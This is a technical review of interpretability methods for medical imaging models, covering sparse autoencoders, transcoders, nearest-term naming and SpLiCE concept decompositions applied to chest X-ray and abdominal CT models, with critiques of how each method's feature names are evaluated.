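For *MedSAE* (October 2025, revised May 2026), a team from the University of Turin and the École polytechnique trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the embeddings of the chest X-ray model MedCLIP. To name the features, they measured how the features correlate with 14 labels, then had a second model propose names from example images. After they tested these names, 21 distinct ones remained, including "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart).

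### What MedCLIP learned to match

The images come from CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labelled them with a rule-based program that reads the summary section of each report and marks 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. Twelve are pathologies, and the other two are "Support Devices" and "No Finding". In the training set, 56% of studies are positive for support devices, 40% for pleural effusion and 26% for edema, but only 9% for "No Finding". The patients came from both inpatient and outpatient centres, so they range from very ill to fairly healthy.

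*MedCLIP* uses the same 14 observations as its training target. Each image has a vector $l_{\mathrm{img}}$ with a 1 for every observation that applies and a 0 for the rest, and each sentence has a vector $l_{\mathrm{txt}}$ of the same kind. The similarity that the model should aim for is

$$s = \frac{l_{\mathrm{img}} \cdot l_{\mathrm{txt}}}{\lVert l_{\mathrm{img}}\rVert \, \lVert l_{\mathrm{txt}}\rVert}$$

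When an image labelled with edema and cardiomegaly is paired with a sentence, the target is 1 if the sentence mentions both, about 0.71 if it mentions only edema, and 0 if it is about a fracture. For CheXpert, MedCLIP's developers had no reports and used the labels alone.

Correlations between MedCLIP's features and these labels are therefore partly a result of its training. On CheXpert images, MedCLIP is close to a supervised classifier for the labels MedSAE later uses for evaluation. The training target also depends on an image's whole set of labels, which encourages the model to encode combinations of findings as well as single ones.

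### From 512 numbers to 8,192 features

Any SAE assumes that an embedding is roughly a sum of parts. The team tested this by comparing the embeddings of composite images with weighted sums of their components' embeddings. The cosine similarity was 0.97, which is hard to interpret without a baseline because embeddings of unrelated chest X-rays can also be very similar. If MedCLIP's embeddings were as similar to one another as CLIP's, an equal mix of two radiographs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with a third, unrelated one. If they were only as similar as MedSigLIP's, the figure would be about 0.62, and 0.97 would be much better evidence of additivity.

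Before training the SAE, the team subtracted the average image embedding and rescaled the results to a standard average length. The SAE has 8,192 features, 16 times the number of dimensions in the embedding. About 16 features (0.20%) activate on a typical image, and together they explain 98% of the variance. About 5,700 features ever activate, and the remaining 30% are dead.

Explaining 98% of the variance with 16 features is a good result for an SAE, but MedCLIP's encoder may make that easier to achieve. If training against 14 observations concentrated most of the variance in a few directions, a few features would be enough to explain it.

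### Entropy over the labels

To measure whether a feature is specific to one label, the team built a balanced set of 200 CheXpert images for each of the 14 classes. They computed the Pearson correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the activation of feature $i$ and label $j$, then turned the absolute correlations into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

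The entropy $H_i$ is 0 if a feature correlates with only one label, and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 14 = 3.81$ bits, if it correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 bits for SAE features, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 labels, and 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's original dimensions, equivalent to an even spread over 5.2. By this measure, the SAE features are only slightly more specific than the original dimensions.

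Even this small difference may overstate the SAE's advantage, because the team chose the SAE configuration with the best entropy on the same balanced set and made no such selection for the original dimensions.

The measure can also give an accurate feature a poor score. If each image belongs to only one class, as the paper's "one-hot" labels imply, then a feature's 14 correlations must add up to zero. A perfect detector of effusions would have a correlation of 1 with effusion and $-1/13$ with each other class. Because the formula uses absolute values, the other 13 classes would make up half of the total and the entropy would be 2.85 bits, which is worse than the reported average for real features. A feature would get the lowest possible score, 1 bit, if it were high for one class, low for another and average for the rest.

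The published formula uses base-2 logarithms, but the reported averages would make more sense if the team had used natural logarithms. The maximum would then be 2.64, a perfect detector would score 1.98, and a feature with a random pattern of correlations would score about 2.37, almost the same as the average for the original dimensions. The average for the SAE features would be about a third of the way from the random score to the perfect one. This is a conjecture based on the arithmetic.

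Correlated labels cause a further problem outside the balanced set. *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) points out that CheXpert's labels depend on one another. Edema, for example, appears as an opacity in the lungs, so an excellent edema detector will also correlate with "Lung Opacity". Low entropy doesn't prove that a feature detects a concept either, because a feature that tracks patients with tubes and lines might correlate almost entirely with "Support Devices" without responding to the devices themselves.

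### Names from MedGemma

The team named the features with MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical vision-language model from Google. For each feature, MedGemma received the 15 images with the highest activation and 15 from the middle of the ranking. The team prompted it to name the concept that the images share in about five to ten words, and allowed non-medical answers such as artefacts or the patient's position.

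The choice of example images affects how a feature is described. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing examples for language model features. Descriptions based only on the most strongly activating examples were more specific but missed many weaker activations, while examples from the whole activation range could produce descriptions that were too broad. MedSAE compromises by using a mix of top and middle images.

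The code released with *MedSAE* also includes a script for nearest-term naming. A good reason not to rely on it here is that, according to the paper, MedCLIP's image and text embeddings can be misaligned, which can affect transfer between them. MedGemma avoids this problem by working from the images. But its names are free text, so comparing them with RadLex or UMLS terms requires first mapping each phrase to a vocabulary, and a phrase that joins several findings may need several terms.

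MedSAE checks the names with the detection test, which Paulo and colleagues introduced for language models. MedGemma receives a feature's name and description, together with 30 random images that activate the feature and 30 that do not, and classifies each image by whether it contains the concept. Guessing would average 50% accuracy. Among the SAE features, 21 distinct names reached an accuracy of about 70% or more, compared with only two among MedCLIP's original dimensions.

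A shuffled control breaks the link between names and features. If the judge did just as well after shuffling, its accuracy would not be evidence for any particular name. This could happen if features generally activated on sicker patients, since a name like "severe pulmonary edema" would then fit many of them. But the control cannot detect a population mode. In the earlier intensive-care example, the ward feature would still score 75% as "pleural effusion" and about 50% under the name of a finding equally common on all wards.

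MedGemma also tests the names it wrote, so if it mistakes some other shadow for an effusion, it can make the same mistake in both steps and confirm the wrong name. The 30 activating images come from all the images that activate the feature, so they can include some that MedGemma was shown when it wrote the name. The team says medical experts still need to check the names.

However, a small judge may reject good names. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges gave lower scores, and the MedGemma version used here is small, with 4 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each. A feature with an accuracy of 60% might have a correct name that the judge cannot apply reliably.

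### How many names would pass by luck

With 60 images per feature, 70% accuracy means 42 correct answers. A judge who tossed a coin for each image would have a 0.13% chance of getting at least 42 right on any one feature, but would probably do so on a few features out of thousands. The paper does not report how many features the team tested. The table compares the number of published names with the number expected from coin tosses if the team tested all 5,700 or so live features, the assumption that gives the most names by chance.

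| Correct answers out of 60 | Accuracy | Names observed | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or more | 82% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 46 or more | 77% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 45 or more | 75% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 44 or more | 73% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 43 or more | 72% | 17 | 3.1 |
| 42 or more | 70% | 21 | 7.7 |

So luck could explain about a third of the 21 names, mostly those near the threshold. It cannot plausibly explain the top name, or more than one or two of the top eleven. The calculation treats the 60 answers as independent, which is not quite right for rare features, because the team reused images when a feature had too few.

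The comparison with MedCLIP's original dimensions depends even more on the number of features tested. Two of the 512 dimensions passed, a rate of 0.39%. If the team tested all 5,700 live features, the 21 that passed give a rate of 0.37%, and the SAE produced more names because it had more candidates. If they tested only 1,000 features, the SAE's rate would be 2.1%, about five times the rate for the original dimensions. The SAE's rate could be somewhat higher in either case, since the published list leaves out duplicate names.

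Individual accuracies are uncertain too. For a feature that scores 73% on 60 images, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Picking the highest scores from a large set also makes it likely that many of them are overestimates.

Research on language models suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 features per experiment under different conditions. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. When only the random draw of examples changed, this share was 0.18 for detection scores in one model and 0.07 in the other, where 0.50 would be only moderate. The ten or twenty best features in one draw overlapped with the best in another about as much as chance would predict. Scores were much more stable when a different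 model wrote the descriptions, with shares of 0.75 and 0.85.

These results come from text, and features of radiographs may behave differently. The simplest check for MedSAE would be to repeat the detection test for the 21 features, using 60 new images per feature. Features that passed by luck would then score about 50%.

### What the 21 names describe

Many of the names overlap. Nine mention edema, and three of these also mention cardiomegaly: "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema" and a longer version that adds congested blood vessels. Five describe effusions, and two describe normal radiographs. The team removed exact duplicates but kept different wordings of the same idea.

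On a plain reading, 11 of the 21 names combine separate findings, or a finding with a device. The highest-scoring one, at 82%, is for severe edema with trapped air and subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin). Four names include lines, tubes or cardiac devices, and one of the names for normal radiographs includes the patient's upright position. Such details could be part of what the feature detects, or signs of the type of patient.

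A feature that detects severe disease and a feature that responds to a particular patient population would both get names of this kind. This is an inference from the names, and MedSAE did not test it. For example, "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" would be a fair name for a feature that detects severe heart failure, but MedGemma would probably give the same name to a feature that responds to bedridden hospital patients.

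The detection scores limit how weak the association can be. If a judge recognises every case of the named finding, the accuracy is $(1 + a - b)/2$, where $a$ is the share of activating images that show the finding and $b$ is the share of non-activating images that do. For "pleural effusion" in CheXpert, $b$ is about 0.40, so an accuracy of 73% requires an $a$ of about 0.86. For edema, $b$ is about 0.26, so the same accuracy requires an $a$ of about 0.72. A mode feature could reach these levels only if it tracked a group in which the finding is very common.

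To separate the explanations, a researcher could sort images into four groups, with or without edema and with or without an enlarged heart, and compare the feature's average activation across them. The images should be matched for projection, equipment and patient age. The table gives the expected pattern for each explanation.

| Images | Edema detector | Detector of the combination | Population mode |
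|---|---|---|---|
| Edema and enlarged heart | High | High | Same in all four groups |
| Edema only | High | Lower | Same in all four groups |
| Enlarged heart only | Low | Lower | Same in all four groups |
| Neither | Low | Low | Same in all four groups |

The detection test cannot make this comparison because it draws its non-activating images at random. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating examples needs refinement.

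Some details in the names are also doubtful because MedCLIP's training did not directly reward encoding them. Seven names specify a side of the body, as in "Right-sided pleural effusion with loculations" (fluid trapped in separate pockets). MedCLIP's 14 observations do not distinguish left from right, and its developers mirrored half of the training images at random without changing the labels, which would encourage the encoder to ignore the side. A researcher could test these names by mirroring the images. If a "right-sided" feature activates just as strongly on the mirrored version, the name should not include a side. The 14 observations also do not include loculations, cavities or air under the skin.

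### CXR-LanIC: features of a diagnostic classifier

MedSAE decomposes a general-purpose embedding, so its features may not matter for any diagnosis. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started with a classifier instead. They built it by adding a small network to BiomedCLIP's image encoder, then trained it on MIMIC-CXR to recognise cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, edema, consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

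The researchers decomposed the classifier with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict something other than their input. Each transcoder takes the embeddings of an image and its matching report, 1,024 numbers in total, and predicts the classifier's internal activations. It has 15,000 features, of which 32 can be active at once. The researchers trained 100 transcoders on different random subsets of the data, which gave 1.5 million candidate features, and reduced these to 5,000 "patterns".

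An advantage of this design over MedSAE is that features must help predict what the classifier computes, so they are less likely to represent properties that the classifier ignores, such as the scanner model. They can still represent population modes, because the classifier itself may rely on signs of intensive care to predict effusions.

Including the report in the input is a more serious problem. The researchers took the diagnostic labels from the "impression" section of each report, and the transcoders receive text from that same section. A "pleural effusion" pattern could therefore activate because the report mentions an effusion, even if nothing in the image embedding indicates one. A final classifier built on these patterns could also be getting the diagnosis partly from the report. A researcher could test this by pairing each image with another patient's report and checking whether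 the pattern follows the image or the report.

The 5,000 patterns do not yet have individual names. The researchers chose them by how often they activate, how consistent their top images and reports look, and how clinically relevant they seem. They sorted them into six categories, including 1,500 pulmonary patterns, 600 pleural patterns and 500 artefacts. The method section describes having Claude Sonnet 4.5 name each pattern from its top images and reports, but the experiments section lists this step as planned, along with a check by the same model and a review of 100 cases by radiologists.

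The reported accuracy of 0.88, averaged over diagnoses, is for the original classifier, before the decomposition. Tang and colleagues call the pattern-based version's accuracy competitive but give no separate figure. The 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds, because most findings are absent from most images. With CheXpert's label frequencies, and uncertain cases counted as negative, a classifier that always answered "absent" would average about 0.80 on the same five findings. MIMIC-CXR has different label frequencies, so its exact baseline will differ.

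## Abdominal CT: naming Merlin features by the nearest medical term

MedSAE and CXR-LanIC both start from images that strongly activate a feature. *MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, April 2026) instead named sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of abdominal CT scans by the nearest medical term, which requires no example images. A language model then compared the names of each scan's most active features with the patient's report. For a typical scan, the report supported about a third of the names in one collection and fewer than a tenth in another.

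### How Merlin links scans to text

The embeddings come from Merlin, a vision-language model for three-dimensional CT scans that Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained on 15,331 abdominal scans from one academic medical centre. A contrastive loss matched each scan with the "findings" section of its report, using 512-dimensional embeddings. A second loss trained the image encoder to predict the diagnosis codes from the same hospital visit, grouped into 1,692 conditions.

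Blankemeier and colleagues call the codes weak supervision, because a code may reflect the patient's general health rather than anything visible in the scan. The second loss therefore directly trains the encoder to recognise types of patient. The codes added little to Merlin's accuracy, but they are a reason to expect some features of an SAE trained on these embeddings to follow population modes.

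Merlin's ability to match scans with text also depends on how the text is written. The findings sections average about 390 tokens (words or pieces of words), so training alternated between whole sections and passages about a single region, such as the liver. Zero-shot classification of 30 findings reached an average F1 score of 0.741 with this splitting and 0.656 without it. Medical vocabulary terms are shorter than either kind of training text, so Merlin may embed them less reliably.

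On scans from another hospital, Merlin's F1 score was 0.647. The test data had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a classifier that always answered "present" would score 0.667, assuming F1 is calculated for the positive class as usual. Merlin still did well on conspicuous findings such as pleural effusion and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), but worse on subtle ones such as appendicitis. Nearest-term naming relies on the same comparison between images and text, so it will probably work better for some terms than for others, and less well on unfamiliar scans.

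### One SAE for each collection

Haque and colleagues kept Merlin frozen and used two collections of scans. Merlin Plus has 25,494 scans with reports and detailed anatomical annotations. Abdomen Atlas 3.0 has 9,262 scans from 17 public datasets, with reports and tumours marked voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel). For each collection, they trained a separate basic SAE on the image embeddings alone, with a penalty on the sum of the activations. They do not report the reconstruction error, the average number of active features or the number of dead ones, so it is unclear how much of each embedding the features capture.

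The paper also gives two different widths for the SAE. The method section sets the number of features equal to the number of terms in the vocabulary, so that each feature matches one term. The implementation details set it to twice the length of the embedding, which would be 1,024 if the researchers used Merlin's 512-number embeddings. They probably did, because the naming step needs image and text vectors of the same length. In that case, both descriptions can be true only if the vocabulary has exactly 1,024 terms. The paper does not give the vocabulary's size or explain the discrepancy.

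To build the vocabulary, the researchers searched UMLS for anatomical and pathological terms and their synonyms, then had ChatGPT add more synonyms. Merlin's text encoder turns each term $t_i$ into an embedding $e_i$. For a feature $j$ with direction $w_j$, the name is the term with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{w_j \cdot e_i}{\lVert w_j\rVert \, \lVert e_i\rVert}, \qquad \hat{t}_j = \arg\max_{t_i} \alpha_{ij}$$

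The formula names each feature separately, so several features can get the same term while other terms go unused, even if there are as many terms as features. Features can also get different synonyms for one finding, which makes the names look more varied than they are.

### Checking the names against the report

For each scan, the researchers gave MedGemma the names of the most active features, one at a time, along with the patient's report. MedGemma assigned probabilities to three verdicts: Aligned (the report supports the term), Unaligned (the report contradicts the term or does not support it) and Uncertain. The researchers used the most probable verdict for each name. A scan's score for each verdict is the share of its names that received it, so the three scores add up to 1.

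This check avoids a weakness of MedSAE, in which MedGemma both wrote and tested the names. Here each name is the medical term nearest to the feature in Merlin's embedding space, and MedGemma only tests it. MedGemma is given the radiologist's report but not the scan, so the check measures agreement with the report.

With the 25 most active features, the median Aligned score on Merlin Plus was about 0.30 to 0.35, or roughly eight names out of 25. Uncertain scores were usually below 0.1, so well over half the names on a typical scan were Unaligned. On Abdomen Atlas, the median Aligned score was below 0.1, or at most two names out of 25, and the median Unaligned score was above 0.8.

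When the researchers extended the list to 35 features, the Aligned score on Merlin Plus fell moderately and the Uncertain score rose. They take this as a sign that stronger activations tend to have better-supported names. The same pattern would also appear if the strongest features were active on nearly every scan and had names that fit nearly every report.

The scores barely changed when the researchers raised MedGemma's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0 to 0.5. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but that doesn't show its verdicts are correct, since a judge that always answered "Unaligned" would be just as stable. The paper also compares distributions of scores across scans, which can stay the same even if verdicts on individual names change. Radiologists would have to judge a sample of the same names and reports to check the verdicts, and Haque and colleagues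 leave validation by clinicians to future work.

### Do the reports omit what the scans show?

Haque and colleagues attribute many of the Unaligned verdicts to incomplete reports. Radiologists often leave out normal or secondary findings, so a name can correctly describe the scan but have no support in the report. The researchers suggest that the low scores on Abdomen Atlas likely reflect differences in how much its reports contain and how they are written.

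Some public CT reports have such gaps. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a different collection, CancerVerse, whose reports contain only sections about cancer and omit most of the anatomy. If the Abdomen Atlas reports also concentrate on tumours, a feature correctly named "ascites" would often count as Unaligned.

The explanation is less convincing for Merlin Plus. Merlin's reports describe each organ system in detail, yet most names were Unaligned. In scans with middling scores, Haque and colleagues found that the unsupported names were often details of procedures or rare findings. A radiologist might leave out a slightly enlarged vein but would usually mention a rare disease, so those names are more likely to be wrong than merely missing from the report. The researchers also say the pattern suggests overprediction.

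The two collections also differ in ways unrelated to how complete their reports are. Merlin Plus has exactly as many scans as the public release of Merlin's own dataset, so it is probably the same collection with added annotations. If so, about 60% of its scans were in Merlin's training set, each paired with the report that MedGemma later used as the standard. Abdomen Atlas is much less like Merlin's training data. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) describes an earlier release, also with 9,262 scans, that came from 88 hospitals and covered several phases of contrast injection. In Merlin's own data, 97% of scans were from a single phase. The researchers also trained a separate SAE for each collection.

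Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Shortening the reports.** Researchers could cut the Merlin Plus reports down to the sentences about tumours and have MedGemma judge the same names again. If the Aligned score fell from about a third to below a tenth, incomplete reports could account for the difference between the collections. If it barely fell, the scans or the SAEs would be the likelier cause.
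- **Separating Merlin's training scans from its test scans.** A higher Aligned score on the training scans would mean that part of the result depends on Merlin having seen those pairs before.
- **Checking names against the image.** The earlier release of Abdomen Atlas marks seven types of tumour. For each Unaligned name that refers to one of them, researchers could look up whether the scan shows that tumour, and whether it does so more often than scans on which the feature is inactive. Organ names would be useless here, because nearly every abdominal scan shows a liver. For findings without masks, such as ascites, radiologists would need to read a sample of scans.

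A simpler change would be to split the Unaligned verdict into contradicted names and unmentioned names. "No ascites" in a report is evidence against the name, but no mention of ascites is weak evidence at most. Counting the two separately would show how many Unaligned verdicts omission could explain.

### Why the nearest term is weak evidence

Even with complete reports, nearest-term naming would return a term for every feature, including features that no term describes. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from everyday photographs, where a feature for baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. In that paper's SAE, specific features encode only what broader ones leave out, so the direction for baked potatoes means little without the direction for potatoes. Adding the broader feature's direction before searching for the nearest term produced a sensible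 name. MedConcept's SAE doesn't have this nested structure, but its features also combine to form an embedding, and the naming formula is applied to each one separately.

A larger vocabulary raises the best cosine similarity by chance, even if none of the added terms fits the feature. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.044 for 512 dimensions. The highest of 1,000 such values is about 0.14 on average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 0.17. These are rough estimates, and the true figures for Merlin will differ because real embeddings are not spread evenly through the space.

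Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, measured the similarity for the language model GPT-2-small. They trained SAEs on its activations at each layer and compared every feature's direction with the embeddings of its 50,257 tokens. For a standard SAE, the similarity between a feature and its nearest token was mostly about 0.1 to 0.2, and no feature reached 0.8, the cutoff for a close match. A random direction in this 768-dimensional space would have a best match of about 0.15, by the same rough calculation as before, so many of the nearest-token names may be little better than arbitrary.

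*VASAE* adds a loss term that pulls each feature towards its nearest token during training. In all but the last layer, between 89% and 94% of features passed the cutoff, and the SAE explained as much variance as before (0.965 on average). The SAE had as many features as there were tokens, but the features' names covered only about 53% to 56% of the tokens because many features shared a name. Zhang and colleagues warn that even a close token is a starting point for inspection and does not explain what the feature does.

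The equivalent control for MedConcept would be to report each feature's similarity to its chosen term alongside the highest similarities that random directions reach with the same vocabulary. The paper gives no similarities. Researchers could not simply reuse the 0.8 cutoff, because the modality gap can make similarities in Merlin low even for the right term. The margins over random directions and over the next-best term with a different meaning would be more informative.

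A constant gap between image and text embeddings would not change which term is nearest to a feature, just as it does not affect zero-shot classification. Schrodi and colleagues found that a class can have different neighbours in images than in text, and a mismatch like that would do more harm. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that any misalignment between images and text in Merlin carries over to the names they give its features.

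Terms whose text embeddings are far from the average are also more likely to be chosen by chance, because their similarities to random directions are more extreme, both high and low. This might partly explain why some names refer to procedures and rare findings, although the paper does not test it. Researchers could reduce the effect by subtracting the average text embedding from every term's embedding and rescaling the results to equal length before choosing names.

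Bare terms also lack the contrast between the paired prompts that Merlin uses in zero-shot classification, such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites". The word "ascites" occurs in both positive and negative reports. A feature whose direction is close to "ascites" might therefore respond to scans on which radiologists tend to comment on ascites, whether or not they find any.

### Baselines with random names and other patients' reports

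A name can also count as Aligned because it suits almost everyone. Suppose eight features activate strongly on every scan and have names such as "liver" and "abdominal aorta". Nearly every full report mentions these structures, and MedGemma might count a mention of a normal organ as support. Eight of the 25 names would then be Aligned for nearly every patient, giving a score of about 0.32. That is within the range reported for Merlin Plus, even though these eight names would not distinguish one patient from another and the other 17 could all be wrong.

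A baseline would show how much of the score arises in this way, but the paper includes neither random terms nor shuffled reports. Wittenmayer and colleagues used a random baseline when they evaluated feature names on everyday photographs. For each image, a language model judged whether the things named by the ten most active features were present. They then repeated the test with ten names drawn at random from those the same method had assigned. Their method beat its random baseline by 42.8 percentage points, and two older methods beat theirs by 26.2 and 20.4 points. Each method needs its own baseline because a set of common, generic names can score well by chance.

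Researchers could test MedConcept against a random baseline by drawing 25 names for each scan from all the names in the SAE and having MedGemma compare them with the same report. If the random names also scored about 0.30 on Merlin Plus, selecting the active features would not improve the score. The same baseline would help interpret the low scores on Abdomen Atlas, since any set of names scores low against a report that mentions very little.

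A random-name baseline would not reveal the problem in the example, where the same eight names appear for every patient. If only one name in ten in the whole SAE suited every report, and the rest suited almost none, the random baseline would be about 0.10, and the real score of 0.32 would look like a large improvement. A shuffled-report baseline, which keeps each scan's names but replaces the report with another patient's, would reveal the problem because the score would stay at 0.32.

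Researchers could go further and choose the replacement report from a similar patient, which would test for population modes in the same way as calculating an AUROC within groups. The table gives the expected change in the Aligned score under each baseline, assuming the generic names belong to unusually active features.

| Why the names are Aligned | Random names | Random patient's report | Similar patient's report |
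|---|---|---|---|
| They suit almost every patient | Falls | Same | Same |
| They suit a type of patient | Falls | Falls | Same |
| They match this patient's findings | Falls | Falls | Falls |

As in other matched comparisons, "similar" should mean similar in characteristics such as age and scanner, not in a diagnosis such as cirrhosis. If reports were matched on cirrhosis, many of the replacements would also mention ascites.

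For the two older methods, Wittenmayer and colleagues also subtracted each feature's average activation before ranking the features. In MedConcept, this would remove features that are equally active on every scan from the top 25, leaving those that are unusually active for a given patient.

None of these baselines assesses an individual feature, because MedConcept's scores are averages over the names on a scan. The scores also cover only active features. Suppose reports support "ascites" for 60% of the scans that activate a feature with that name. The feature would be a useful marker of ascites if reports supported the term for only 5% of the other scans, but its activation would carry no information about ascites if that rate were also 60%. Researchers could measure the rate by having MedGemma check the term against the reports of scans on which the feature is inactive, then repeat the comparison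 among similar patients.

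## Describing an image with a fixed list of terms: SpLiCE, CLEAR and Mammo-CLIP Dissect

MEDCONCEPT learns features first and names them afterwards, whereas the methods in this section start from a fixed list of terms and use only those terms to describe each image or each unit of a network. The terms they assign can still be wrong. In the studies below, such methods labelled a frontal chest X-ray "lateral view" and a unit in a mammography model "peri-implant fluid", which a mammogram cannot show.

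### How SpLiCE chooses terms

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web image captions, without near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each term into an embedding. SpLiCE then describes an image by giving each term a weight, which is zero for nearly all terms.

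The modality gap prevents a positively weighted sum of text embeddings from coming close to an image embedding. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average term embedding from each term embedding, then rescales the results to length 1. After this centring, the average similarity is zero within images, within texts and between the two.

If $z$ is the centred image embedding and the columns of $C$ are the centred terms, the ideal description uses the fewest terms that come close enough to the image:

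$$\min_{w \ge 0} \lVert w\rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(z, Cw) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of weights above zero. Since trying every combination of terms would take too long, SpLiCE solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

This resembles the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that the directions are fixed in advance and SpLiCE finds the weights separately for each image. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ was set so that an image received 5 to 20 terms.

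The weights cannot be negative because a negative amount of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstruction improved slightly, but the terms matched human captions less well.

A hypothetical example in two dimensions shows how the result depends on the list of terms. A radiograph shows an effusion and an enlarged heart but no chest tube, and its centred embedding is $(0.8, 0.6)$. "Pleural effusion" points along $(1, 0)$ and "enlarged heart" along $(0, 1)$. These terms are at right angles, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ each weight is the term's cosine similarity to the image minus 0.2, which gives 0.6 for "pleural effusion" and 0.4 for "enlarged heart". The other rows of the table either add "heart failure" at $(0.8, 0.6)$ or replace "pleural effusion" with "chest tube" at $(0.8, -0.6)$.

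| Vocabulary | Weights | Cosine similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, enlarged heart | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.998 |
| Pleural effusion, enlarged heart, heart failure | 0, 0, 0.8 | 1.000 |
| Chest tube, enlarged heart | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.990 |

All three descriptions fit almost perfectly. The second replaces two visible findings with a diagnosis, and the third includes a tube that is not in the image. "Chest tube" gets its weight because its text embedding is similar to that of "pleural effusion", which might happen if reports often mention the two together.

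### The assumptions behind the weights

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee a sparse description:

- Each image contains only a few concepts.
- CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores everything else, such as lighting and camera angle.
- The embedding is linear in the concepts, so it is a weighted sum of one vector per concept.
- The image and text encoders represent the same concept by the same vector.

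They do not claim that the conditions hold exactly. Their proof also assumes that the embedding of a word is the vector for its concept. This assumption is doubtful for a word such as "ascites", which radiologists also use when ruling the finding out.

To test linearity, the researchers placed two photographs in opposite quarters of a blank image and found the weighted sum of their embeddings closest to the embedding of the composite. The weights were close to one half each, and the cosine similarity was about 0.76. For two captions joined together, the similarity was 0.88. Two everyday photographs had an average similarity of about 0.3 in this version of CLIP, so an equal mix of two would have a similarity of only about 0.37 to an unrelated third. MedSAE reported 0.97 in a similar test, but its embeddings may be much more similar to one another.

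The result supports rough additivity for objects placed side by side. The test does not cover findings that overlap on a radiograph, such as an effusion that hides part of the heart's outline.

Negation is another problem. When Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every term in the vocabulary, the new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to the originals, or 0.61 after centring. Adding "no effusion" to a radiology vocabulary would therefore not reliably represent the absence of an effusion, at least in a model that treats negation as CLIP does. The embeddings of "effusion" and "no effusion" would be so similar that a small error in the image embedding could decide which term received the weight.

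### Good predictions from a poor reconstruction

SpLiCE preserves much of CLIP's ability to classify images. With 20 to 35 terms per image, zero-shot accuracy was unchanged at 0.96 on one set of everyday photographs and fell from 0.92 to 0.83 on another. The vocabulary preserved this ability much better than 15,000 random directions or a set of directions learned from the images.

However, the vocabulary was often no better than the random directions when measured by cosine similarity to the original embedding. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to CLIP also encoding properties without semantic content, which the terms cannot express. If so, the condition that CLIP encodes only concepts does not hold.

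Random directions do well partly because there are so many to choose from. The rough calculation used for nearest-term naming suggests that the best ten of 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions can together reach a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with any image, and the best 20 about 0.65. SpLiCE also adds the average image embedding back before the comparison, which raises the similarity whatever the terms are, especially when the embeddings are as close together as those of chest X-rays. Researchers who use SpLiCE on radiographs should therefore compare centred embeddings and report the score of a random vocabulary.

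Zero-shot accuracy is better evidence because random directions do badly on it. But a vocabulary of terms has an advantage whether or not the terms are correct, because the reconstruction is built from text embeddings and zero-shot classification compares it with other text embeddings. For example, a weight on "chest tube" would bring the reconstruction closer to the prompt "pleural effusion" even if the image showed no tube.

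Some of the terms SpLiCE assigned were wrong in this way. "Doll" was among the seven most common terms for photographs of kimonos, although all the images showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. "Lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies, but the researchers found purple flowers in nearly half of those images. The weights alone are not enough to tell a visible object from an association, so someone has to look at the images.

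### Terms from chest X-ray reports

In *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG*, Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues (2026) used SpLiCE to help a language model write radiology reports. They took the 200 most frequent two-word phrases in the training reports as the vocabulary and embedded them with CXR-CLIP, a contrastive model trained on MIMIC-CXR. For each image, they added the five phrases with the largest weights to the language model's prompt as keywords.

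Their experiments used 156,344 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and 3,307 from IU X-ray, a smaller public collection. They tested LLaVA-Med, which has medical training, and a second system that pairs CXR-CLIP's image encoder with a general language model. They compared prompts containing the image alone, the image with keywords, the image with the reports of three similar cases, and all of these together. The table gives F1 scores pooled over 14 findings, which a program extracted from both the generated report and the radiologist's report.

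| Dataset and system | Image only | With keywords | With similar reports | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
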